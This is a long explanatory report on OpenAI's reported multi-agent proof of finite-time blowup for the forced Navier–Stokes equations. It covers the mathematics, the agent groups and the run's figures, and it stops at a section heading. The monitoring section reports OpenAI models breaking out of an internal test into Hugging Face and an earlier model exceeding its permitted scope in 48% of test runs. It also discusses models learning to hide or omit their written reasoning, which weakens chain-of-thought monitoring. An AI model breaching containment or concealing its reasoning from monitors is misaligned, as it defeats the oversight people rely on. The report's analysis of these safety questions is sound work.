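# OpenAI's 10,000-agent system for the Navier–Stokes proof

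## The fluid problem, the proof and the basic terms

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of liquids and gases, can break down. The announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a paper of about 165 pages, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. OpenAI says that about 10,000 AI agents running at the same time reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

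Engineers and scientists use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that the equations always have generalized solutions, but nobody knew whether those solutions stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. To judge the system that settled it, a reader needs a rough understanding of the problem, the proof and a few terms in OpenAI's account.

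### The equations and the four alternatives

For a fluid of constant density the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν (the Greek letter nu) is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as gravity.

The first line is Newton's second law applied to a small parcel of fluid. Its left side is the parcel's acceleration, which arises because the velocity at a fixed place may change with time (∂u/∂t) and because the parcel may drift to a place where the fluid moves differently ((u · ∇)u). On the right, −∇p is the force that pushes fluid from high pressure toward low, and νΔu is the friction between neighboring layers, which evens out differences in velocity. The second line is the condition that the fluid is incompressible, which means that as much fluid flows into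 any small region as flows out. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

The difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by itself. A fast, uneven flow can make itself faster and more uneven, while friction works to smooth it out. Mathematicians have long known that the flow stays smooth in two dimensions. In three, the fear was that the speed somewhere might grow without bound in a finite time, which is called a blowup or singularity. This does not happen in real fluids, because they consist of molecules, while the equations treat them as continuous. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, reassures readers that aircraft and weather forecasts are safe.

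The official statement of the problem, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), requires a proof of any one of four statements. In these statements, a function is "smooth" if one can differentiate it any number of times, so neither the function nor any of its derivatives has jumps or kinks.

- A: In unbounded space with no external force, every smooth starting flow that dies away fast enough at large distances leads to a solution that stays smooth forever, with bounded energy.
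- B: With no external force, every smooth starting flow that repeats periodically in space leads to a solution that stays smooth forever.
- C: In unbounded space, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth force, both dying away fast enough, for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.
- D: There is a periodic starting flow and a periodic force, both smooth, for which no smooth periodic solution lasts forever.

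A and B are claims about every starting flow, and they set the force to zero. C and D need only one example each, and they let the solver pick a force. Howlett calls this allowance a loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* A proof of C therefore leaves A open. OpenAI proved C and D. About ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with heavy use of AI, settled the unforced question by proving blowup without any force. They also formalized their proof in Lean. Tao (2026) announced their result on November 20 in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

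### What the theorem says

According to OpenAI's theorem, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force that sets a fluid at rest in motion and makes its top speed grow without bound as time t approaches 1. The force acts only within a bounded region and for a limited time, and it remains smooth at t = 1 and afterward. Before t = 1, the flow is smooth everywhere and its total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.

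The last two conditions rule out trivial answers, because it would be easy to drive a fluid to infinite speed with an infinite force or infinite energy. Here the force can put only a finite amount of energy into the fluid, and OpenAI derives the energy limit from that.

One flow that blows up is not quite enough to prove statement C, because another flow with the same start and force might stay smooth. The paper rules this out by showing that any smooth solution with bounded energy, the same force and the same start must match the constructed flow at every time before t = 1, and so must also blow up. For statement D, OpenAI shrinks the flow to fit inside a unit cube and fills space with copies of it. The copies never touch, so each behaves as it would alone.

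### How the construction works

It is easy to find a force that produces a given incompressible flow, because the force is whatever is left over when the flow is put into the equations. The hard part is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth, because terms that grow to infinity then have to cancel almost perfectly.

OpenAI starts with a vortex in which fluid spirals in toward a vertical axis and escapes along it, up and down. The fluid spins faster as it moves inward, although viscosity carries some of the spin away, and the core shrinks into an ever thinner column. Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, and this outer flow needs no force. The core and the outer flow do not match in the ring-shaped zone between them, and keeping the vortex in shape there would take a force that becomes infinite at t = 1.

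So the construction adds pulses to this zone, which are small ripples that run around a complete ring. A tiny external force starts each pulse, the difference in speed between neighboring layers supplies its energy, and viscosity then damps it. A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the pulse can still transport momentum. Fluid that moves outward while spinning slightly faster than average carries angular momentum outward, and fluid that moves inward while spinning slightly slower than average adds to the net outward transport. Two families of pulses, carrying angular and axial momentum in different proportions, together supply the push that the vortex lacks and so cancel the part of the required force that would have become infinite.

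Smaller errors remain. Each round of corrections makes them fade faster near the singular point by a fixed amount, and once all the corrections are added, the remaining error fades faster than any power of the distance to that point. OpenAI then restricts the flow to a bounded region, which requires a smooth force. The f in the theorem is the sum of this force and the error that remains.

The design needs this force, even though it is faint near the singular point. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that a flow with this vortex's growth rates and perfectly symmetric core cannot blow up if the force vanishes near that point. The force also cannot be analytic there. Analyticity is a stricter condition than smoothness, because an analytic function's values in one small patch determine the function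 all around it.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the underlying strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The proof's details are long and dense. Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) needs roughly 180 pages for a readable version of the vortex part alone. It calls OpenAI's work a major advance and leaves the pulses to a companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

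### How fast the core shrinks and speeds up

The fluid's speed can go to infinity while its energy stays limited because the fast-moving core shrinks. The paper gives the rates in terms of τ = 1 − t, the time left before the blowup, and a fixed number h between 0 and 1/100. The core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its length like τ^(1/2−h), so its volume, which is proportional to the radius squared times the length, shrinks like τ^(3/2−h). The speed around and along the axis grows like τ^(−1/2−h). Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy scales like τ^(1/2−3h). Because h is so small, this exponent is positive, and the core's energy falls to zero as its speed goes to infinity.

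Take h = 0.005 as an example and let τ fall from 1 to 10^-6, one millionth of its starting value:

| Quantity in the core | Scaling law | Change when τ falls from 1 to 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | falls to 0.1% |
| Length | τ^(1/2−h) | falls to about 0.107% |
| Volume | τ^(3/2−h) | falls to about one billionth |
| Speed | τ^(−1/2−h) | grows about 1,070-fold |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2−3h) | falls to about 0.12% |

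The speed squared grows by a factor of more than a million, but the volume shrinks by a factor of nearly a billion, so their product falls. The column also becomes thinner relative to its length, but only by about 7% over the range in the table. The laws give the rates up to constant factors and hold only close to the blowup. Because the fluid starts from rest, the table illustrates these rates rather than the flow's full history.

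### Language models, tokens, agents, Codex and Lean

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting a small piece of text, called a token, and adding it to the text so far. A token is often part of a word, but it can also be a whole short word or a mathematical symbol. Companies count the tokens a model reads (input tokens) separately from the tokens it generates (output tokens). Output tokens normally include the model's working as well as its finished answer. OpenAI published totals for output tokens only.

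By default, a language model answers a prompt (the text that a person or another program gives it) and stops. An agent is a running copy of a model that keeps working toward a goal over many steps. It might write some code, run it, read the result, change its plan and send a message to another agent. Ten thousand agents are ten thousand running copies of the same model, each working from its own text. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model that it described as significantly more capable than its earlier model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's figure is for concurrent agents (those running at the same time), so the total number started over the whole effort may have been larger.

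Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It writes and runs programs on a user's instructions and can also sift through large amounts of text. In this project, OpenAI used it to gather useful findings from separate groups of agents and turn them into new prompts.

In Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the steps before it. A proof in an ordinary paper relies on its readers to fill in small steps and notice mistakes. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the code. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that producing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently, and that OpenAI nevertheless posted its Lean version at the same time as the written one. GPT-6 Astra formalized the proof.

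The Lean code is public in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository. It covers statements C and D for every positive viscosity, along with a second result that OpenAI released the same day. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* presents that result, in which the frictionless equations blow up from a smooth starting flow with no external force. Anyone with the free Lean software can download the files and run the check with two commands. As Quanta Magazine notes, people still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean means the same thing as the one mathematicians set out to prove.

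## The model, the agents and how they shared results

OpenAI's system consisted of a language model and a setup that let thousands of copies of it work on the same problem. OpenAI describes both in a few hundred words of its announcement, and an interview and a thread on X add a little. Much of the other coverage either restates OpenAI's description or guesses at the details it omits.

### A model a few days into its training

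OpenAI says it had been training the model since August 28 and was still training it when it published the proof on September 8. The first agents started about four days after training began, and the system produced the proof about four days later.

Training gradually adjusts a model's weights, the huge collection of numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) the day after the agents found the proof. In it, he describes AI as something that developers grow more than design, by repeatedly applying one fairly simple adjustment with an enormous amount of computing.

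Developers usually train a model in stages. During pretraining, the model works through vast amounts of text, and each adjustment makes the token that actually came next a little more probable. During reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. If the model solves a problem in three of sixteen attempts, the next adjustment makes the reasoning in those three more probable and the reasoning in the other thirteen less probable. In the New York Times report *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz explains that the method suits mathematics because answers there are clearly right or wrong, a distinction that is much harder to pin down in creative writing or ethics.

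OpenAI has not said which stage of training began on August 28. Pretraining a leading model from scratch has usually taken weeks or months, so it seems unlikely that four days of pretraining could produce a model ready for a Millennium Prize problem. It seems more likely that OpenAI began a new round of reinforcement learning on a model it had already pretrained, in which case much of the model is older than the date suggests. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging*, reported on August 20 that the company was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. It is not known whether the training that began eight days later was connected to the halted model.

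OpenAI also moved its agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available during the effort. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training, and switching to a later one is technically simple. An agent's work so far is text (its notes, its code and the messages it has received), which a newer copy of the model can read as well as the old one could. But OpenAI does not say when it switched, or whether the agents continued from their old notes or started afresh.

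As a result, no single model produced the proof. An idea from the second day and its correction on the fourth may have come from different sets of weights. Repeating the run exactly would require both sets and the time of the switch.

### "Significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra"

OpenAI made strong claims about the model's ability but gave almost no numbers to support them. In the announcement, it claimed unprecedented performance on its benchmarks, including those for mathematics. In its thread on X the same day, OpenAI (2026) called the model "a step-function improvement on many benchmarks", meaning a sudden jump rather than a gradual rise. It named no benchmark and gave no score in either place. It also did not disclose the model's size, training data, training method or the amount of computing used to train it.

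Scores on the best-known tests might not have helped much anyway, because GPT-6 Astra was already close to the maximum on them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system copes with unfamiliar puzzles. So the jump OpenAI saw must have shown up on other tests, or in something besides the final score, such as the number of attempts a model needs.

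The theorem is better evidence than any of this, but it reflects the combined effect of the model, the thousands of agents, OpenAI's hints and the computing power used. Isolating the model's contribution would require running GPT-6 Astra in the same arrangement with the same prompts, and OpenAI has reported no such test.

The model is probably a general one that OpenAI did not build for mathematics. Pachocki writes that the company could probably make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on that, but that it gives priority to automating AI research and to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people would want). The remark is about OpenAI's models as a whole, so this one may still have had extra mathematical training.

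OpenAI does not appear to have said which released model, if any, this one became. The obvious candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, ten weeks after the proof. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. The timing fits, but the published figures do not settle the question. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific tasks, each time at less than a third of the cost. Its price is 80% of its predecessor's, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

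A lower price might suggest that the September model was a different one, perhaps larger and more expensive to run. The cheaper product could still be derived from it, since companies often train a small model to imitate a large one and then sell the small one. For now, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the public has access to the model that found the proof, a related model or neither.

### What the agents could read and run

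OpenAI says the agents had tools "such as" reading from a cached version of the internet and running code, so they may have had others.

A cache is a store of web pages saved earlier. When an agent asks for a paper, it receives the saved copy, which gives it access to a large body of research without a live internet connection. The agents could look up earlier work on fluid equations, including the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy the proof follows. OpenAI has not said which pages it saved or when. The date limits what the agents could have read of other mathematicians' recent work.

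An agent can run code to find out with little effort that an idea is wrong. Some conditions on the flow take only a line of algebra to check, but others are much harder, such as whether the pulses can supply the push that the vortex lacks. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone explains in *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题* (roughly, "OpenAI cracks a Millennium problem") that the available pulses can push only within a limited range of directions. If the required push lies outside that range, making the pulses stronger achieves nothing, and one has to change the main flow instead.

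A program can test such a condition at thousands of points in a few seconds. Passing at every point would not prove that the condition holds between them, but a single clear failure is enough to discard a design before anyone tries to prove it. Leiphone adds that altering the flow to bring the push back into range can upset conditions that had already been met. Quick numerical tests are valuable in that kind of search. OpenAI has not said which calculations its agents ran, or whether they used Lean while looking for the proof. It mentions Lean only for the stage afterward.

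### Groups that could not talk to each other

OpenAI divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could message others in their group, and the only way OpenAI describes for information to pass between groups was through its staff and tools. Nearly 100 agents worked together on the Euler equations. The group that resolved Navier–Stokes had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once.

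The 10,000 figure is widely repeated but imprecise. "On the order of" usually means the nearest power of ten, which would allow 5,000 or 20,000. OpenAI wrote "around 10,000" on X, while Metz wrote "as many as 10,000", which turns an estimate into an upper limit. The announcement gives the figure for the one group that found the proof, so the total was higher if other groups were working on Navier–Stokes at the same time. OpenAI also moved agents over from other problems partway through, so the group may have reached this size only late in the run.

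For each problem, OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the statement. With Navier–Stokes, it suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others. A and B say that solutions always stay smooth, while C and D say that they can break down. In *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the technology company noze gives the natural reason, which is that you can pursue both answers at once if you do not know which is true.

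Keeping the two camps apart probably also helped because agents in a mixed group might have settled on one answer long before they had good grounds for it. Proving smoothness involves looking for a quantity that stays under control in every possible flow, while proving breakdown takes just one flow where control fails. If the same group had worked on both, each argument for one side would also have been a reason to give up on the other.

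OpenAI calls A and B the versions that would give a proof and C and D the versions that would give a disproof. The two pairs are not strict opposites because only C and D allow an outside force, so a statement from each pair could both have been true. Alpöge and Buckmaster's unforced blowup later showed that the groups trying to prove smoothness could not have succeeded.

### How findings crossed between groups

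The groups were not sealed off for the whole run. Information passed between them in at least two ways, and both went through prompts.

The first result shared was the agents' finished solution to the Euler problem, which OpenAI put into the prompts of the agents working on Navier–Stokes. This gave them a worked example of a smooth flow breaking down, though in a fluid without friction.

The other route was for sharing unfinished work. OpenAI says it encouraged the groups to explore diverse approaches and then, "after some time", used Codex to consolidate the most useful insights from each. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results. OpenAI calls this cross-pollination, and the group that found the proof was among those guided this way.

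A round went roughly as follows. The groups worked separately and built up notes, partial arguments and failed attempts. Codex went through this material and picked out what looked useful. The selection then went into a new prompt for a group, which continued from there with ideas its own members had not had. Agents could therefore receive an idea without being in contact with the agents that had produced it.

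Material from every group could be worth collecting, because even a finding from the wrong side might help. For example, a group trying to prove smoothness might have an argument that works for every flow except those that concentrate in a thin column. Although this doesn't prove smoothness, it gives a group looking for a breakdown a hint about where to look. This example is hypothetical, as OpenAI has given no example of what it actually passed on.

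It is a little unclear who did the selecting. According to the announcement, Codex did. But Metz reports that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between the teams, and quotes one of them, Dan Roberts, comparing the role of the people involved to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups". The two accounts are compatible if people told Codex what to look for and then decided what to do with its output. Neither account settles how much OpenAI's staff contributed, which could range from spotting the decisive idea among thousands to simply triggering the process every twelve hours.

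OpenAI also doesn't say how many rounds there were, how long the summaries were or whether every group received the same one. These details matter because a summary that goes to every group makes the groups more alike, and if Codex's summary presents a false lemma as promising, the error spreads to groups that would not have made it themselves.

### Other ways to organize many agents

OpenAI's ten thousand agents sent one another millions of messages, so they were not working independently. The simplest approach would have been to give each agent the whole problem to solve alone, which would also have prevented one agent's mistakes from misleading the others. But if an agent had proved a useful lemma and then got stuck, the others could not have used that lemma. Independent attempts work best when a single agent can complete the solution, which is hard for a proof this long.

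Another common arrangement puts one agent in charge. This coordinator divides the task, gives each worker a piece and assembles the results, so the workers don't need to talk to each other. The arrangement suits work that is easy to divide, such as translating the chapters of a book. It is harder to use on an open problem, because nobody knows at the start what the pieces are. Once the agents had the outline of the proof, they could have split it into the vortex, the pulses and the later corrections, but finding that outline was a large part of the problem.

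The agents could instead all share one open message board. Good and bad ideas would then spread at once. Agents that run on the same model are likely to find the same ideas convincing, so ten thousand of them might all pursue the first promising approach and leave the others unexplored.

OpenAI's design is somewhere among these. Keeping the groups separate preserved some of the variety that independent attempts would give, and the consolidation rounds let ideas spread at times OpenAI chose. Programmers have long used a similar compromise in evolutionary search, where a computer improves a population of candidate solutions by copying and varying the best. In the "island model", several populations develop separately and occasionally exchange a few of their best members. OpenAI has not said that it based its design on this model.

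All of this concerns communication between the groups. Most of the system was a single group of ten thousand agents, and OpenAI's description does not make clear how that group was organized internally. It could have had a coordinator, a shared message board or many small teams.

### What OpenAI has not published about the system

OpenAI released a long paper on the mathematics and the code for checking it. It does not appear to have released anything comparable on the system, and the interviews and posts since September have added little about it. Roberts's bumblebee remark is among the more informative.

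OpenAI does not mention any division of labor among the agents, such as some proposing ideas while others check them, but some of the coverage describes one. Leiphone writes that certain agents searched for the shape of the vortex, while others tried ranges of parameters, checked the direction of the push, looked for lemmas or tracked why a route had failed. These are reasonable guesses about the jobs that such a proof requires, and someone could infer them from the finished paper, but they are not evidence of how the agents organized themselves. Leiphone also claims that the agents went through every possible branch in 88 hours, which cannot be right, because there are infinitely many flows to try.

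OpenAI counts 2.7 million messages for the whole Navier–Stokes effort. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs can never have exchanged a direct message. Sending every message to every agent would not have worked either. If messages averaged 100 tokens, each agent would have had to read 270 million tokens, and current models typically take in around a million at a time. There must have been some way of deciding which agents saw which messages, perhaps small teams, channels for particular topics, shared files or a search tool. The method affected which ideas the agents could combine, and it may have mattered as much as the number of agents.

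Because of the same limit on reading, an agent that works for days cannot look at all the text it has produced at once and has to rely on summaries or saved files. Summaries lose detail, and in a proof the lost detail may be the condition that makes a lemma true. OpenAI does not say how the agents kept their notes, whether they shared a record of established results, or how long each agent ran before another replaced it.

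Perhaps the most interesting gap is how the group agreed that it had a proof. OpenAI says that the Lean work took another 17 hours after the agents reached their resolution, so some person or procedure had already accepted the proof before the computer check was complete. Agents may have refereed each other's arguments, or OpenAI's mathematicians may have read a draft. A group this large would surely have produced wrong proofs as well, and it would be useful to know how many it announced and how the errors were found. The Lean check removes any worry about the final answer, but in a subject without such a check, a system would depend on this earlier decision to accept a result.

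noze concludes that outsiders can reproduce the method today, though not the capability, since the model is unavailable. That seems too generous. Another laboratory could copy the outline, with separate groups, opposing versions of the problem and occasional consolidation. It would have to invent the message routing, the memory and the rule for stopping by itself, and it could not tell whether a failure came from a weaker model or from a poor choice about one of these.

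OpenAI appears to have kept at least some of the missing material, since it says it offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster all of the prompts it had used. The prompts would show what the groups knew at each stage and what the consolidation rounds added, but the public has only OpenAI's description.

### Monitoring and isolation

OpenAI says it maintained "the same strict safeguards" throughout the effort that it applies to all evaluations of its frontier models, including monitoring and isolation. It gives no further details in the announcement and repeats the statement almost word for word in its thread on X.

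Monitoring here means that people or programs check what the agents write and do for signs that they are going beyond their task. Isolation means limiting what the agents can reach in the outside world, and is unrelated to the separation between groups. The cached internet provides some isolation because agents can read saved pages but cannot log in anywhere or send anything out. Running code is harder to contain because a program can try to open its own connection. Protection against this depends on the computer environment in which the program runs, which OpenAI has not described.

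The comparison with OpenAI's other evaluations became less reassuring after an incident in July 2026. A group of OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test meant to stay inside the company. Gizmodo reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and that OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. OpenAI later said that it had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

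The Navier–Stokes model is presumably different from the one in the July incident, since its training began on August 28. The agents also had a very different job, as nobody had asked them to attack anything. But the July incident shows that an OpenAI evaluation could fail to contain agents even with safeguards in place. How far the September statement can be trusted therefore depends on what OpenAI changed in the six weeks between the incident and the statement, which it does not say in the announcement.

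After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its permitted scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but GPT-6 Astra only formalized the proof. The agents that searched for it ran on the newer model, for which OpenAI has published no such result. Some of those agents faced the kind of impossible task that the test covers, because they were trying to prove that solutions always stay smooth.

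Monitoring so many agents is difficult. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million messages would need 7,500 hours, or about ten months without sleep, and would still not have read what the agents wrote but didn't send. Programs, quite possibly other language models, must have done most of the monitoring. Such monitors can miss things, and how much they miss depends partly on how openly the agents write down their reasoning.

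OpenAI monitors the model mainly by reading its chain of thought, the working that it writes before it acts or answers. The company tries to reward only results, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in that working. According to Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's own evaluations showed at the time of the run that it could rely on this method less and less, because models were getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning and could do more without writing any.

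Pachocki gives another reason, which applies directly to a system like this one. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. This blurs the line between the private reasoning it wants to leave alone and the behavior it wants to correct. In a group of ten thousand agents, much of the thinking presumably takes place in the messages. A monitor may be able to collect them easily, but the original argument for trusting the text is weaker here because an agent writing to other agents is in a different position from one reasoning privately. Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

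None of this suggests that anything went wrong in September. No report of an incident during the run has surfaced, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the July break-in, which is some reason to think it would disclose another. But the lack of reports is weak evidence, because there would also be nothing to report if the monitors had missed a problem. The Lean files don't help either, since they would be identical whatever the agents had done along the way. To check the statement, an outside evaluator would need the log of network connections, the monitors' alerts and a large sample of the messages. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these for the Navier–Stokes run, or to have named an outsider who has examined them.

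## What the 88 hours, the messages and the tokens measure

Outsiders don't have the agents' logs, so they have to judge the size of the run from a few numbers in OpenAI's announcement. The best known, 88 hours, is the time from the launch of the first agents, on any problem, to the proof. Most of the agents may have spent much of that time on something other than Navier–Stokes.

### The order of events

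On Tuesday, September 1, after hearing a rumor that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI launched its agents on all six open ones, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. It also gave them a few other high-impact problems and a set it called "easier", which included whether the frictionless Euler equations can break down.

The agents solved the Euler problem first. Nearly 100 of them worked together for about 50 hours and proved that the equations can break down. OpenAI says the result came as a surprise. Its staff then considered Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and added the Euler solution to the agents' prompts. During the effort, they also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training and used Codex to pass findings between groups, but OpenAI does not say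 when it did either.

The agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean, finishing on Sunday, September 6, about 105 hours after the first launch.

OpenAI gives dates but no clock times, though the dates narrow the possible times. If the first agents started on Tuesday, September 1, the Lean work followed the proof without a break, and the 105 hours ended on Sunday, then the agents started no earlier than about 3 p.m. on Tuesday. They would have finished the proof between roughly 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on Saturday.

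### How long the agents had the Euler result

OpenAI does not say when the Euler run began. If it began with the first launch, it ended around hour 50, on Thursday evening or early on Friday. That left the agents about 38 hours to work on Navier–Stokes with the Euler solution in their prompts. If the Euler run began later, they had less time. The 38-hour estimate could also be slightly too low, because the 50 hours may include time the agents spent writing up a proof the staff had already seen.

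The token totals are consistent with roughly the same number of agents running throughout, nearly all of them on other problems before the shift and on Navier–Stokes after it. OpenAI counts about 300 billion output tokens for all problems together and about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. Spread evenly over 88 hours, 300 billion tokens come to about 3.4 billion an hour. At that rate, the agents would produce about 130 billion in the 38 hours after the shift.

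The match may be a coincidence. OpenAI has not said that the rate was steady or that work on the other problems stopped on September 5, and it gives no start date for the groups that tried the different versions of Navier–Stokes. But more than half of the tokens went to problems that OpenAI moved agents away from, which is easier to explain if the Navier–Stokes group became large only late in the run.

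The other 170 billion tokens may still have been useful. Later in September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that OpenAI was close to a further result. It is unclear whether that result came from the same run.

OpenAI gives 10,000 as the size of the group that found the proof and 88 hours as the time since the first launch. It never says that the group was that large for the whole period. Much of the coverage misinterprets the 88 hours. For example, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* says that around 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours.

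The larger group cannot have started after the Euler run and found the proof 88 hours later, as Quanta Magazine describes. The two periods would add up to 138 hours, so even if the agents had started in the first minute of September 1, they would have finished on the evening of September 6, a day too late. Quanta's figure of almost 5 million messages is likewise the total for all problems, of which 2.7 million were for Navier–Stokes.

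The effort began on September 1, the start date given in both OpenAI's announcement and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI deployed the 10,000 agents on August 28, which is when OpenAI began training the model. An 88-hour run from that date would have ended by September 1.

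### What the Euler agents proved

In the unforced Euler flow that OpenAI constructs, the velocity gradient, which measures how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, grows without bound. In the Navier–Stokes theorem, the speed itself grows without bound.

The proof builds the flow in stages. Each stage starts from a smooth flow and adds a ripple with a very short wavelength in a small region around the center. Such a ripple can be steep without being fast. If its velocity is sin(kx)/k, its steepest gradient is always 1, but its top speed is 1/k, which is only 0.001 when k = 1,000.

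In the original flow, neighboring layers slide past one another. This shear turns and amplifies the ripple until it has a strong shear of its own. The next stage starts from the combined flow, and the new shear amplifies another, more sharply localized ripple. The stages become short enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the gradient at the center grows without bound.

All these ripples have to be present from the beginning, because no force can add them later. OpenAI makes each one so faint at the start that the sums of the ripples and of all their derivatives converge, which keeps the initial flow smooth. If the fluid stayed smooth past the final moment, it would have to stay close to the flows built at the successive stages. But the gradients of those flows grow without limit, so the fluid cannot stay smooth.

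The pulses that hold the vortex in shape in the Navier–Stokes proof are also faint ripples that draw on the shear around them. Both papers cite earlier work by Lifschitz and Hameiri and by Friedlander and Vishik on how short waves evolve in a moving fluid. The Euler solution may therefore have given the Navier–Stokes agents a useful tool as well as a reason for optimism.

The agents could not have taken the whole design from the Euler proof. That proof needs ever shorter ripples, each becoming the main source of shear in turn, and viscosity damps short ripples most strongly. In the Navier–Stokes proof, new pulses replace those that die away, while a single shrinking vortex does the concentrating. OpenAI has not said which parts of the Euler solution the agents used.

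The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* confuses two Euler results by crediting the unforced one to Alpöge and Buckmaster. According to OpenAI, its own agents proved the unforced version, and the two mathematicians had proved a version with a smooth force. OpenAI recognizes their priority for the forced version.

### Averages per agent

OpenAI publishes totals but no averages. Dividing the Navier–Stokes totals by 10,000 agents gives an idea of the scale, though some of the per-agent averages depend on whether the agents ran for the full 88 hours or only the last 38.

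| Average for 10,000 agents | Over 88 hours | Over 38 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per agent | 13 million | 13 million |
| Output tokens per second, each agent | about 41 | about 95 |
| Output tokens per second, all agents | about 410,000 | about 950,000 |
| Messages sent per agent | 270 | 270 |
| Time between one agent's messages | about 20 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| Output tokens per message sent | about 48,000 | about 48,000 |

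Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. Even at 38 hours, the total would be more than 43 years. The result came quickly in large part because so many agents ran at once, so the 88 hours alone are a poor measure of how much work the problem took.

Most of the text the agents wrote did not appear in the finished paper. If a page of dense mathematics takes 1,500 tokens, the paper contains about 250,000 tokens, and the agents wrote roughly half a million tokens for each token in the paper. The rest must have included failed attempts, calculations, program code, repeated checks and drafts, but OpenAI has not disclosed the proportions.

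The agents also wrote far more than they sent to one another. If a typical message was 500 tokens long, messages made up about 1% of the output. They may have included the most important conclusions, but a person who read all the messages would have missed nearly all of the working behind those conclusions.

On the other problems, the agents wrote about 77,000 tokens for each message, compared with about 48,000 on Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes agents therefore sent about 60% more messages for the same amount of writing. Perhaps agents in a very large group have more to tell one another, or the Euler solution gave them a common plan to discuss. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

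At the same rates of 41 to 95 tokens a second each, the 100 agents in the Euler run would have written roughly 0.7 to 1.7 billion tokens in 50 hours (5,000 agent-hours). That is well under 1% of the total for all problems. Even a group ten times as large would have written only a few percent of the total in the same time.

These averages are rough. The figure of 10,000 agents is an estimate for one group, but the 130 billion tokens probably cover every group that worked on Navier–Stokes, including those that tried to prove smoothness. If so, the true averages per agent are lower. The number of agents also changed as OpenAI moved them between problems, and some may have run for days while others stopped after an hour. An agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish, so its speed when writing must have been higher than its average.

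### The text the agents read

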